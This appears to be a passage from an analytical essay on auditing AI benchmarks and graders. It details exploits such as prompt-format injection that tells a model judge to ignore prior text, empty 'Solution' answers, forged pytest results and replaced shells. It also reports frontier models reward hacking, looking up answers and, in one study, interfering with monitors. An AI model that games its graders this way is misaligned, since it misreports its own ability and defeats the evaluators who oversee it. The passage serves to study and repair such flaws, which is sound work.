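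*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* gives the standard example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its trainers watch through cameras that a robber or the AI might tamper with. The trainers reward answers that look right to them. One model could earn this reward by reporting what it knows about the diamond, and another by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two models give the same answers until tampering makes the video misleading.

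Paul Christiano, who founded the centre, alternates between proposing a training method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned model. One story is enough to reject the method, even if it describes an unlikely case, but it has to be specific and consistent with what people know about the world. Filling in the details can refute a story without any experiment. In one of his stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating its atoms. He noticed a contradiction, because the simulation would have to contain the computer running it, but found that a more complicated version of the story avoided this.

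The contest applied this standard to other people's ideas. The centre listed the situations that had defeated earlier proposals. To win between $5,000 and $50,000, an entrant had to propose a training strategy that survived all of them, so that the judges would need a new counterexample to defeat it. An entrant could also argue that the listed situations were impossible or contradicted one another. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the judges received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

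The judges graded counterexamples by how much each one assumed. Many entrants suggested rewarding the model when its answers helped a second AI with some task, since honest answers carry useful information. The judges replied that a dishonest model could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words. They thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals with this flaw got only an honourable mention. Other entrants prevented this by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. To break these proposals, the judges had to assume that a model could efficiently hide information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these proposals prizes.

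All of this took place on paper. The judges admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls", and they were not sure their own counterexample to one family of proposals was computationally feasible.

Some critics have questioned what Christiano counts as a plausible failure story. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and sees no need for an exact boundary because he expects the remaining stories to become more far-fetched as the methods improve. Others object that the stories involve unrealistically simple models, such as one that reasons by strict logical deduction. He answers that a training method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. Another objection is that every method must fail somewhere. He replied in 2021 that he saw a 25–50% chance of finding one with no plausible failure story, and he thought even a failed search would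 show which cases are hard.

The exchange about cryptography is the most relevant to evaluations. A commenter asked Christiano why he wasn't more pessimistic, given how often security proofs have failed to keep real systems safe. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe in advance the attacks that succeed despite a proof, and that the people who build the systems mostly have other priorities. If he is right, many designers have ignored accurate descriptions of attacks, but he was reporting an impression and had not counted cases.

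The low standard suits the Alignment Research Center's work because rejecting a design on paper takes little effort, while a misaligned AI could do enormous harm. A benchmark maintainer who applied the same standard would have to reject every benchmark, since anyone can tell a plausible story about how one might fail. The centre wrote that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", so they don't help estimate p. More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of the centre, described a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's internal structure.

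### Reading a grader that ignores the answer

Graders written in ordinary program code leave much less room for dispute. FieldWorkArena is a benchmark in which agents study images, videos and manuals from factories, warehouses and shops, and answer questions such as whether anyone in a picture is missing protective equipment. *Yesterday's eval tested a model. Today's eval tests a worker*, a post by the outsourcing company Firstsource, describes an audit of the benchmark by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that the validation function never checked whether the answer was correct, so one action that sent an empty response passed all 890 tasks.

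A reader of such a function could have predicted that result. Let v(a) be the score for answer a, and suppose the code checks that the agent has replied but not what the reply contains. Then v(a) = v(a′) for any two replies a and a′, so if any reply to a task has ever passed, all replies to it pass. Someone who doubts this can check it by rereading the function.

It is still unclear whether this function produces the published scores. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki et al., 2025) describes a different procedure, in which the user passes the agent's logs to a separate evaluation program and a language model compares each answer with the correct one. If the published scores come from that program, an empty response would pass the validation function but still fail the benchmark, and someone who had read only the function would be wrong about the scores. To rely on reading alone, a critic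 has to trace how an answer becomes a published score.

The critic also has to read the code itself and not a description of it. For questions about time, Takahashi and colleagues print the numerical part of the score as

S = T_d / T_th,

where T_d is the error in the answer and T_th is 60. Taken literally, a perfect answer earns 0 and an answer that is wrong by 60 earns full marks. The matching formula for distances subtracts the error term from 1, so this one is probably a misprint, and the program may well do the right thing. A report based on the printed formula should lead the maintainer to check one line of code before doing anything else.

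The language model in the same procedure is harder to reason about. Earlier graders of this type sometimes failed correct answers for being wordy, so Takahashi and colleagues changed the rule to accept any answer that contains the required information. An agent might exploit this rule by listing every possible answer. Asked how many workers lack helmets, it could reply that the number might be zero, one, two or three. The rule as written accepts this reply because it contains the right number. A sensible judge would reject it, but nobody can tell from the written rule how often this model would.

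### When an argument can replace a run

Reasoning can settle whether an exploit works if the grader is fixed code, only a few steps lead from the answer to the score, and none of those steps depends on how a model responds. BLEU and a validation function that ignores its input both meet these conditions.

If code always gives the same output for the same input, a reader can work out the result without running it. An argument based on reading the code is weaker if the result also depends on files left in a container, a live website or a setting that differs between machines. Readers could therefore check the grading half of the SWE-bench argument without a container, but they needed one to check the claim that a patch could forge the log.

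Longer arguments are less likely to hold because small doubts add up, as they do in a safety case with many components. If a careful reader is 95% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, a two-step argument has a 90% chance of holding, a three-step argument 86% and a ten-step argument 60%. With the illustrative costs in the previous section, withdrawing a benchmark without a test requires 89%, which the two-step argument just reaches and the three-step argument misses. The ten-step argument is still well above the 22% needed for a fix that costs 5. Doubts are often not independent, though. For example, a reader who misunderstands pytest may get several steps wrong at once.

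Wang and colleagues found it easier to check a score than a reported flaw, which is one reason their auditing program has to produce a working exploit as well as a list of suspected flaws. Simple searches can find some dangerous patterns in code, such as a grader that executes text supplied by the agent. They are less effective at finding mistakes in scoring logic, some of which are exploitable only on certain tasks or with certain grading models.

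An argument is weakest when the score comes from a model. A reward model's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned weights, and no one can tell what it will reward by reading them. A critic may have good reason to expect it to favour long answers, for instance because the people who supplied its training data did. But the critic can only guess how strong the effect is, and whether a padded answer with no content would ever outscore a good one. The same is true of a model acting as judge, and replacing the judge with a newer version can invalidate an argument that was previously correct.

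The missing evidence is often easy to get in these cases. A maintainer who receives the list-every-answer exploit can send such replies straight to the judge, without running an agent. If the judge rejects all of them on 50 randomly chosen tasks, the maintainer can be about 95% confident that it would accept them on fewer than 6% of the benchmark's tasks, since 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. That result applies only to the wording the maintainer tried, so a critic who can suggest better wording has a reason to ask for another test.

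## Exploits that auditors built and ran

An auditor usually learns more from running an exploit than from describing it, because a run shows which of several plausible tricks works and how much it changes the score. Running it helps most when the grader is a model.

### Fooling a model judge with a constant answer

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions for chat models. A GPT-4 judge compares each response with a reference model's and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction.

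The auditors first tried the obvious trick of having ChatGPT write persuasive texts, one of which claimed to meet every criterion for accuracy and relevance. These texts won less than 1% of comparisons. A critic who had read the judge's prompt and expected self-praise to work would have been wrong.

A text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did work. That prompt presents the instruction and the two outputs in a fixed format. The null model's answer closes the format early, tells the judge to ignore what came before, and adds a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty outputs. The judge tends to pick the first, which the fake list labels as the null model's. This won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Adding a meaningless prefix found by random search raised the figure to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the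 time. Zheng and colleagues tuned the prefix on other public instructions, so a cheater would not need to see the test questions. Without the length correction, the prefixed answer won 76.9%, so a correction meant to stop long answers from winning had raised the score of a short, empty one.

Judges used in training often have an easier task, because they receive the correct answer and only have to decide whether a response matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many of these judges also accept empty responses. A model had exploited this flaw before anyone described it. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding.

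Zhao and colleagues then sent ten such strings, including a single space and a single colon, to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 73% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 29%, but o1 only 3.4% and Claude 4 only 0.5%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 12% of the time, so larger judges were not always harder to fool. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped, but asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help.

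Retraining the judge worked even better. The researchers generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong answers and added them to the judge's training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though none of the ten was among the added examples, and their verdicts still closely matched those of human graders.

In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a model trained against an ordinary judge began to produce gibberish and then empty strings, which the judge approved. Hardening the judge cut false rewards from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and those that remained went to coherent but incorrect mathematics. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that read a record of an agent's actions and reasoning. False claims of progress in the reasoning raised the rate of undeserved passes by 20–30 percentage points with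 GPT-4o, and by less with o4-mini and gpt-5-mini. Judges with similar accuracy on unaltered records differed in how much the false claims affected them, so a maintainer cannot infer robustness from accuracy. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that scatters emojis through harmful text so that a judge fails to detect it.

Most of these judges are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The tests are still useful because a maintainer can resend ten short strings whenever the judge changes.

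### Measuring the size of a flaw

Running an exploit also shows how much a flaw matters. For *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 popular agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items according to ddkang. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks and designed an experiment to confirm each problem they found. Seven of the ten had graders that could misjudge the outcome, and seven had tasks with shortcuts or tasks that nobody could solve.

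The size of the error varied widely between benchmarks. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a disk that the agent could write to. The password didn't prevent overwriting, so an agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100%. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors by varying the numbers in the inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, loose text matching and an unchecked model judge added 1.4 to 5.2 points to scores. A maintainer could handle WebArena's error with a caveat, but a caveat would not be enough for SWE-Lancer's.

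One error lowered scores instead of raising them. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which made a leading agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

The checklist also guided repairs to CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause with a SLEEP command and infers hidden data from the delay. The grader checked only whether the database log contained a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. This had inflated performance by 32.5%. Another flaw was found when agents kept passing a different attack in trial runs. They were supposed to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Blocking this lowered their success rate by 10%.

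### Ten benchmarks and ten working exploits

BenchJack, the auditing program that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, produces such demonstrations automatically. It guides a coding agent, Claude Code, through three stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The agent finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and maps each point where an AI system's output reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan. It checks for eight classes of flaw, such as leaked answers or a grader that executes submitted text, and records the location and severity of each suspected flaw.
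3. Exploit construction. It writes a script that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any task, runs the script, studies the failures and revises it.

The exploit has to follow rules, since otherwise the script could write "100%" into the results file. It must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its files before the run, and use the standard agent software with a fake model supplying the responses. It may rely only on what a real model could see and do during the evaluation. But the rules don't limit the information BenchJack can use to design the exploit, and it has read the whole grader, which a model under test may never see.

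BenchJack built a working exploit for all ten benchmarks it audited and achieved near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed all 300 tasks in one database section but none of the benchmark's other 603 tasks. The grader for that section ran certain answers as Python code, so one answer could replace the function that compares answers and make every later task pass. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, had hidden its test labels by splitting public data with a fixed random seed. The exploit downloaded the data, repeated the split to recover the labels, and won 74 of 75 contests.

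BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but the evidence for most of them is much weaker. The scan stage records its findings as "detected but not yet verified", and each exploit needed only a few of them. Wang and colleagues write that some flaws may not be exploitable on their own, and they give no false-positive rate. They warn that a lighter version of the tool can hallucinate flaws. They say the full version adds checks and retries, but they don't measure how well these work. Trying to exploit a random 30 of the 219 flaws by hand would have given a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. Until someone does this, a maintainer should treat each flaw on the list as an argument that still needs checking.

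Some of the working exploits also do things that a real agent could not do or might not be allowed to do. In WebArena, the fake model that played the agent also answered the calls to the model judge and declared the agent correct, which no real agent could do. The run therefore demonstrated nothing for tasks that depend on that judge, although an agent might still sway the judge by putting instructions in its answer. The MLE-bench exploit downloads outside data, while BenchJack's instructions forbid the agent to cheat by downloading files. Neither problem affects the SWE-bench hook or the AgentBench exploit.

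Researchers at Berkeley had run similar audits before, and one of their tools had produced 45 working exploits across 13 benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported an April audit whose exploits scored about 100% on six benchmarks, 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. A month later, BenchJack passed every OSWorld task. The earlier score had reflected the limits of the exploit, so it would have been wrong to consider the other 27% of tasks safe.

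### Why a repair can stop the exploit but not the flaw

Wang and colleagues also tested repairs by giving each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which patched the benchmark. The original exploits then failed almost everywhere, but when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks again, it often found another exploit.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed after the patch | How the new exploit worked |
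|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Replaced programs that the checking scripts use |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Wrote the reward file in advance |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Matched test rows to public data |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Changed a library function used in scoring |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Waited three steps, then declared the task impossible |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Padded fake test tools to pass a size limit |
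| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Put a pytest configuration file in a subfolder |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Forged results when the tests imported the project |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Replaced the command shell |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Gave one answer containing every number up to 999 |

The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks (AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena). A maintainer who tested the patches only against the original exploits would have declared almost all ten benchmarks repaired.

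The SWE-bench Verified patch rejected any submission that touched conftest.py or several similar files that Python or pytest loads automatically. BenchJack got around this by putting its code in a new file and adding a line to a project file that Python runs when the tests import the project. The code prints a false pass for each test and ends the process before any real test can run. It passed 400 of the 500 tasks without touching a banned file. Banning files blocks only the routes that someone has already thought of, and it doesn't fix the underlying flaw, which is that the grader accepts results from a process the submission can control.

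Other patches failed for the same reason. The Terminal-Bench patch made the grader read only the text between two random markers that the agent could not guess. But the agent fully controlled the container where the tests ran, so it replaced the shell program and printed false results between the markers. The SkillsBench patch deleted suspiciously small files that might be fake test tools, so BenchJack padded its files with comments.

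According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader reads came from a different user, process or container than the agent's. The patched SWE-bench Pro reads the test logs outside the container and gives the submission a read-only workspace. The new exploit against it worked only on Python projects. If the agent and the tests share an environment, small code changes can't create this separation, so the maintainer has to redesign the evaluation.

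A working exploit is better evidence that a flaw exists than a description is, but a good description can be more useful for repairing it. A maintainer who receives only a malicious conftest.py file may well just ban conftest.py. If the report also explains that the patch controls the process that produces the results, the maintainer knows to separate the patch from that process. The most useful report includes both the exploit and the explanation. After the repair, the maintainer should ask for a rerun of the old exploit and a new attack on the repaired version.

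Repeated patching and auditing helped where the original design was sound. Wang and colleagues alternated patches and new audits for three rounds on the four benchmarks whose first patches had worked best. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, though a different attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

The exploit rate also doesn't measure the damage that patches do to honest work. One OSWorld patch gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls, which prevents cheating but also makes those tasks impossible to pass. Another patch requires at least three other actions before an agent may declare a task impossible. An agent that recognises an impossible task and says so at once now fails, while one that waits three times first passes.

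The FrontierSWE result is less certain than it looks because the new audit used minimal replacements for the real container images, which were unavailable. Some test scripts stopped early because files were missing, which left the forged reward in place. Wang and colleagues describe another exploit that would work even if the scripts ran normally.

### Checking that the exploit left the task undone

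A patch that forges its test results obviously fixes no bug, but when an exploit is a wrong patch that passes weak tests, someone has to show that the patch is wrong. Rajan (2026) learned this by correcting an earlier version of the audit in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

The first version, from June 2026, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran them in the official test environment. For 14 tasks (about 29%), at least one such patch passed. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the same happened for 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. Model fees for both audits totaled less than $15.

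Rajan later compared the passing patches with the official fixes. On 3 of the 14 tasks, the supposed exploit had passed only because it contained the correct fix. Excluding those tasks lowered the rate to 11 of 49, or 22%. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits for 28 of the same 49 tasks in its first run. It had seen 30 lines of each official fix, and without them its rate was 32%. Anyone reporting the share of exploitable tasks should therefore identify the attacker and state what it knew.

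The repairs in this audit were new tests that a model wrote to catch the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the official fix, 65 rejected it, so adding those 65 would have made correct solutions fail. A model judge that read the tests without running them reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

Rajan also found two errors in the audit's own code, neither of which produced a warning. Three of the four repair runs had used the wrong exploit texts, so 19 of the 20 patches targeted in those runs were not the ones that had passed. Another script applied whatever parts of a patch fit and ran the tests anyway. Before acting on a working exploit, a maintainer should therefore check that the whole exploit ran, that an honest solution still passes, and that an obviously bad one fails.

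By November 2026 Rajan had attacked several newer benchmarks, counting an exploit only if it failed an extra check that the official solution passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had one attempt to exploit each task with the tests hidden and usually one more with the tests visible. It exploited 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. In a separate attack on Terminal-Bench's harness, every attempt to tamper with the test runner or reward files failed. The two audits are not directly comparable because BenchJack could revise its exploits many times, but benchmarks can avoid the near-total failures it found in older ones.

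### Whether any published score was wrong

Even if the grader accepts a nine-line exploit file, every published score could have been earned without an exploit. Wang and colleagues concede that they "do not show that frontier models actually invoke these exploits" in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of them hard to create.

The auditors reply that models already hack evaluations without prompting, citing METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs. But those models used other flaws in other evaluations, so the finding can't show that any particular SWE-bench score is too high. The working exploit does show that a high score alone no longer rules out cheating, so anyone who relies on the score needs to look at the submissions too.

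Indirect evidence of exploitation can mislead. Rajan's first version compared 134 models' results on exploitable and robust tasks of similar difficulty. The models passed the exploitable tasks about 14 percentage points more often, with a reported probability below one in a million that this would happen by chance. The later version randomly labelled tasks as exploitable and got a gap that large 8% of the time. Removing the three false exploits shrank the gap to 7.6 points. A stronger attacker's list produced a bigger gap, mostly because tasks that are easy to exploit are also easier to pass.

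Checking the submissions themselves gave clearer results. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed that 12, or 0.9%, were wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, 4 of 142 passing runs were wrong, on tasks chosen mostly because their tests were weak. In the training data for SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks, 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts were wrong. Models made all of these judgements, and Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds. A wrong patch that passes may come from a mistake rather than a deliberate exploit.

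KernelBench looks much worse. Zhu and colleagues found the 31-point error by re-examining programs that an AI system had already written, so the figure reflects inflation in real output. Published results can therefore be off by very little or by a lot, and the success rate of an auditor's exploit is a poor predictor of how much.

### What automation makes cheaper

Automated tools reduce the cost of a demonstration, D in the decision rule. Anyone with a compatible coding agent can load the lighter version of BenchJack as a single file of instructions. Rajan's first SWE-bench audit cost about 12 cents per task in model fees. At such prices, a maintainer who receives a plausible description of a flaw can often demonstrate it without waiting for the critic.

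Building and running an exploit works best when the grader is public, runs quickly and has an obvious wrong answer to test. Large benchmarks are expensive to run in full, so BenchJack's instructions suggest trying the exploit on a sample of at least five to ten tasks. A sample can confirm a flaw in the shared harness but may miss one that affects a single task.

Automation also helps less when only an expert can recognise a wrong answer. In SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 of the 100 sampled tasks had passing patches that Rajan's checks could not classify as right or wrong. One scientific grader accepts a map whose values are all too large by a factor of 1.34, and someone who knows the method has to decide whether that is too lenient.

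Attacking agents can miss flaws in graders. Rajan gave an attacking agent one hour per task on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, and it scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs from 40 tasks, damaged them in 780 ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had scored zero on four of those five tasks and had not finished the fifth.

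Sending "Solution" to a judge takes almost no effort and shows that the reward is available. For a training grader, the most expensive question to answer is whether a model would discover the exploit and come to rely on it, because that requires a training run.

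## How often AI systems use such flaws unprompted

A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, but L, the loss if the flaw stays in place, also depends on how often AI systems use it unprompted. Researchers mostly estimate this rate by searching logs of past runs, and their estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 60%.

### From an early count to the newest

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an early count for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model hacked 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a general suite of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and o3 hacked every run of one of those tasks. When asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the grader had already computed.

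RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function. METR thought this might make the function easier to bypass and give the model the idea of bypassing it, though the tasks may simply have been harder. Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, where o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs both with and without the words "Please do not cheat".

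The newest rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

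With a spread this wide, a single estimate of how often AI systems would use a flaw is wrong for most of them. The midpoint between the highest and lowest rates is about 32%, which is forty times too high for Astra and half the true figure for 3.8 Flash. The spread also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a model can honestly do a share h of a benchmark's tasks, and on the rest it uses a flaw at rate u, always successfully. Then

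score = h + (1 − h)u.

Suppose two models can each do 40% of the tasks without cheating. If one cheated at Astra's rate, it would score 40.5%, and if the other cheated at 3.8 Flash's rate, it would score 77.7%. The 37-point gap would be due entirely to cheating.

An average rate is also a poor estimate of how often a model will exploit any particular flaw. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have the same 0.8% average as Astra. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve a flawed grader. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

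Other tests have found both lower and higher rates of exploitation. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Rogero reports that some models that behaved well on the benchmark's standard tasks hacked the harder variants. He also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, and Cursor's finding that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known fix.

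The maintainer of a public benchmark cannot choose which models people test on it, so L should reflect the models most likely to cheat. A laboratory has an easier job because it can measure its own model on its own tasks.

### Why audits of the same benchmark disagree

Cybench is a set of 40 security challenges from past contests. In each one, an agent must break into or analyse software to find a secret string. Contestants have posted walkthroughs of many challenges online, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer.

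Three reviews of Cybench runs produced very different figures. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old logs in 2025. Stein, Brown and colleagues reviewed successful runs for their Meerkat study in April 2026. In July, researchers at the security company Dreadnode published *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which reports new runs of 22 models on 23 of the tasks. They ran every task under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. The Dreadnode figure below comes from the runs with no instruction about cheating.

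| Review | Rate | Share of what | What counted as cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | All logs | Passing with an answer found online |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | 464 successful runs | Passing by finding a walkthrough or overwriting tests |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 37.1% | 210 successful runs | Passing after searching for the challenge by name or probing the test machinery |

The different denominators explain a small part of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 78 of the 210 passes, but those 78 are 15.4% of all 506 runs without an instruction. As a share of all those runs, their rate is about 50 times CAISI's instead of about 120 times.

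The choice of models and tasks also matters. CAISI's logs came from models released in 2025 or earlier, and only the two strongest, GPT-5 (three cases) and o3 (one case), passed by looking up answers. Kouremetis and colleagues tested mostly newer models. They also used only the medium-difficulty challenges, which a current model may or may not be able to solve honestly, while CAISI used all 40.

The rules given to the models probably affect the rate of cheating most. In the Dreadnode study, models that received no instruction about cheating had a web search tool and no rule against using it to find a walkthrough. Of the 167 runs with an attempt to cheat, 161 involved a web search. Only 15, about 3% of all runs, involved probing the test machinery, which is much harder to excuse. When the instructions banned both, the share of passes with cheating fell to 14.7%. When they also threatened automatic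 failure, it fell to 5.9%, not far above Meerkat's 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that standard instructions in other evaluations may already have suppressed some cheating.

Attempts are a better measure than successes of what a model is inclined to do, since many attempts fail. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts in security tasks that state what is off limits, and every model tested made some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the Dreadnode study, models attempted to cheat on 18.6% of tasks under the plain ban and 8.5% under the threat. Both teams banned cheating and counted attempts, and they got similar results on different tasks.

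The type of flaw can affect how often models exploit it as much as any of these other factors. NIST's review found successful cheating in 4.8% of logs from its private version of CVE-Bench, 16 times the Cybench rate. Some of those tasks asked agents to take down a server through a specific vulnerability, but the grader checked only whether the server had gone down, and several models flooded it with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

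### How much the cheating changes a score

Kouremetis and colleagues report that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. That figure is right only if GPT-5.4 would have failed the other 8 tasks without cheating. When it was plainly told not to cheat, it passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes without that instruction, and passed 20 tasks with no cheating when given it. Both models had apparently looked up answers to challenges they could solve.

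The average follows a similar pattern. Models passed 41.5% of tasks without an instruction and 36.0% cleanly under the ban. This difference of less than 6 points is a better estimate of how much cheating raised the average than the 15-point gap between all passes and clean passes (26.1%) without an instruction. Such comparisons are rough for a single model, because each model tried each task once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change its total by about four tasks.

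Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable without making clear how to correct it. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

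### Training on a flawed grader

In training, even rare use of a flaw can matter. Many laboratories train with GRPO, in which the model writes a group of solutions to each task and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one solution in a group of eight uses an exploit and passes, scoring 1, while the other seven don't use it and fail, scoring 0. The average is 0.125, so the exploit scores 0.875 above it and is the only solution that training reinforces. If all eight pass, none scores above the average and training reinforces none of them. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most on tasks that the model cannot yet do without it.

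If a model uses an exploit in 0.8% of its attempts, about 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain it at least once, since 1 − 0.992⁸ ≈ 0.06. Training could then reinforce the exploit in about 300 of 5,000 groups.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether a flawed grader changes a model this way. The experiment compared training on broken and repaired tasks, as Rajan's audit of training tasks had called for. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and trained two copies of a small coding model with GRPO on the same 250 Python exercises. One copy was rewarded using the exercises' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a much larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each.

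The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but had almost no effect on the trained model. On new tasks, the copy trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained confirmed bugs. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The share did not grow in two other model families either. Training seems to have rewarded errors that the models would have made anyway, without teaching them to look for weak tests.

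These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or much longer training.

Other experiments found large changes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to hack its graders, through synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to hack, and according to Rogero's summary, its rates of deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research also rose sharply. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Because the researchers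 had supplied the hacks, the experiment is evidence of what happens after a model learns one, not of how likely it is to discover one.

Leaving a known flaw in a grader changed the trained model in one experiment and had no measurable effect in the other. Model size may explain part of this, but the kind of flaw probably matters more. A wrong program that slips past three weak tests earns a reward on one exercise but not on the next, so the model has no general trick to learn. The one-word answer "Solution", which came to dominate a training run in an earlier example, worked on every question. The pytest hook would also work on nearly every task that used the same harness. Zhang supports this explanation with arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic errors in the reward sometimes stalled training and sometimes made it collapse, depending on the pattern of the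 errors rather than their overall rate.

In the decision rule, L is therefore much larger for a flaw that one trick can exploit across many tasks. A laboratory that finds a few weak tests can reasonably finish the run and repair them later. Zhang also shows how to find weak tests with little compute, by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and checking which solutions pass the weak tests but fail stronger ones. The tasks this check flagged were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong code (rank correlation 0.80).

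### What logs cannot show

When a critic describes an exploit, a maintainer may reply that nobody has seen a model use it. How much that is worth depends on how many logs someone has searched and how well. Suppose reviewers search n logs, catch a share d of the cases and find none. The highest rate of use u that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − du)ⁿ = 0.05.

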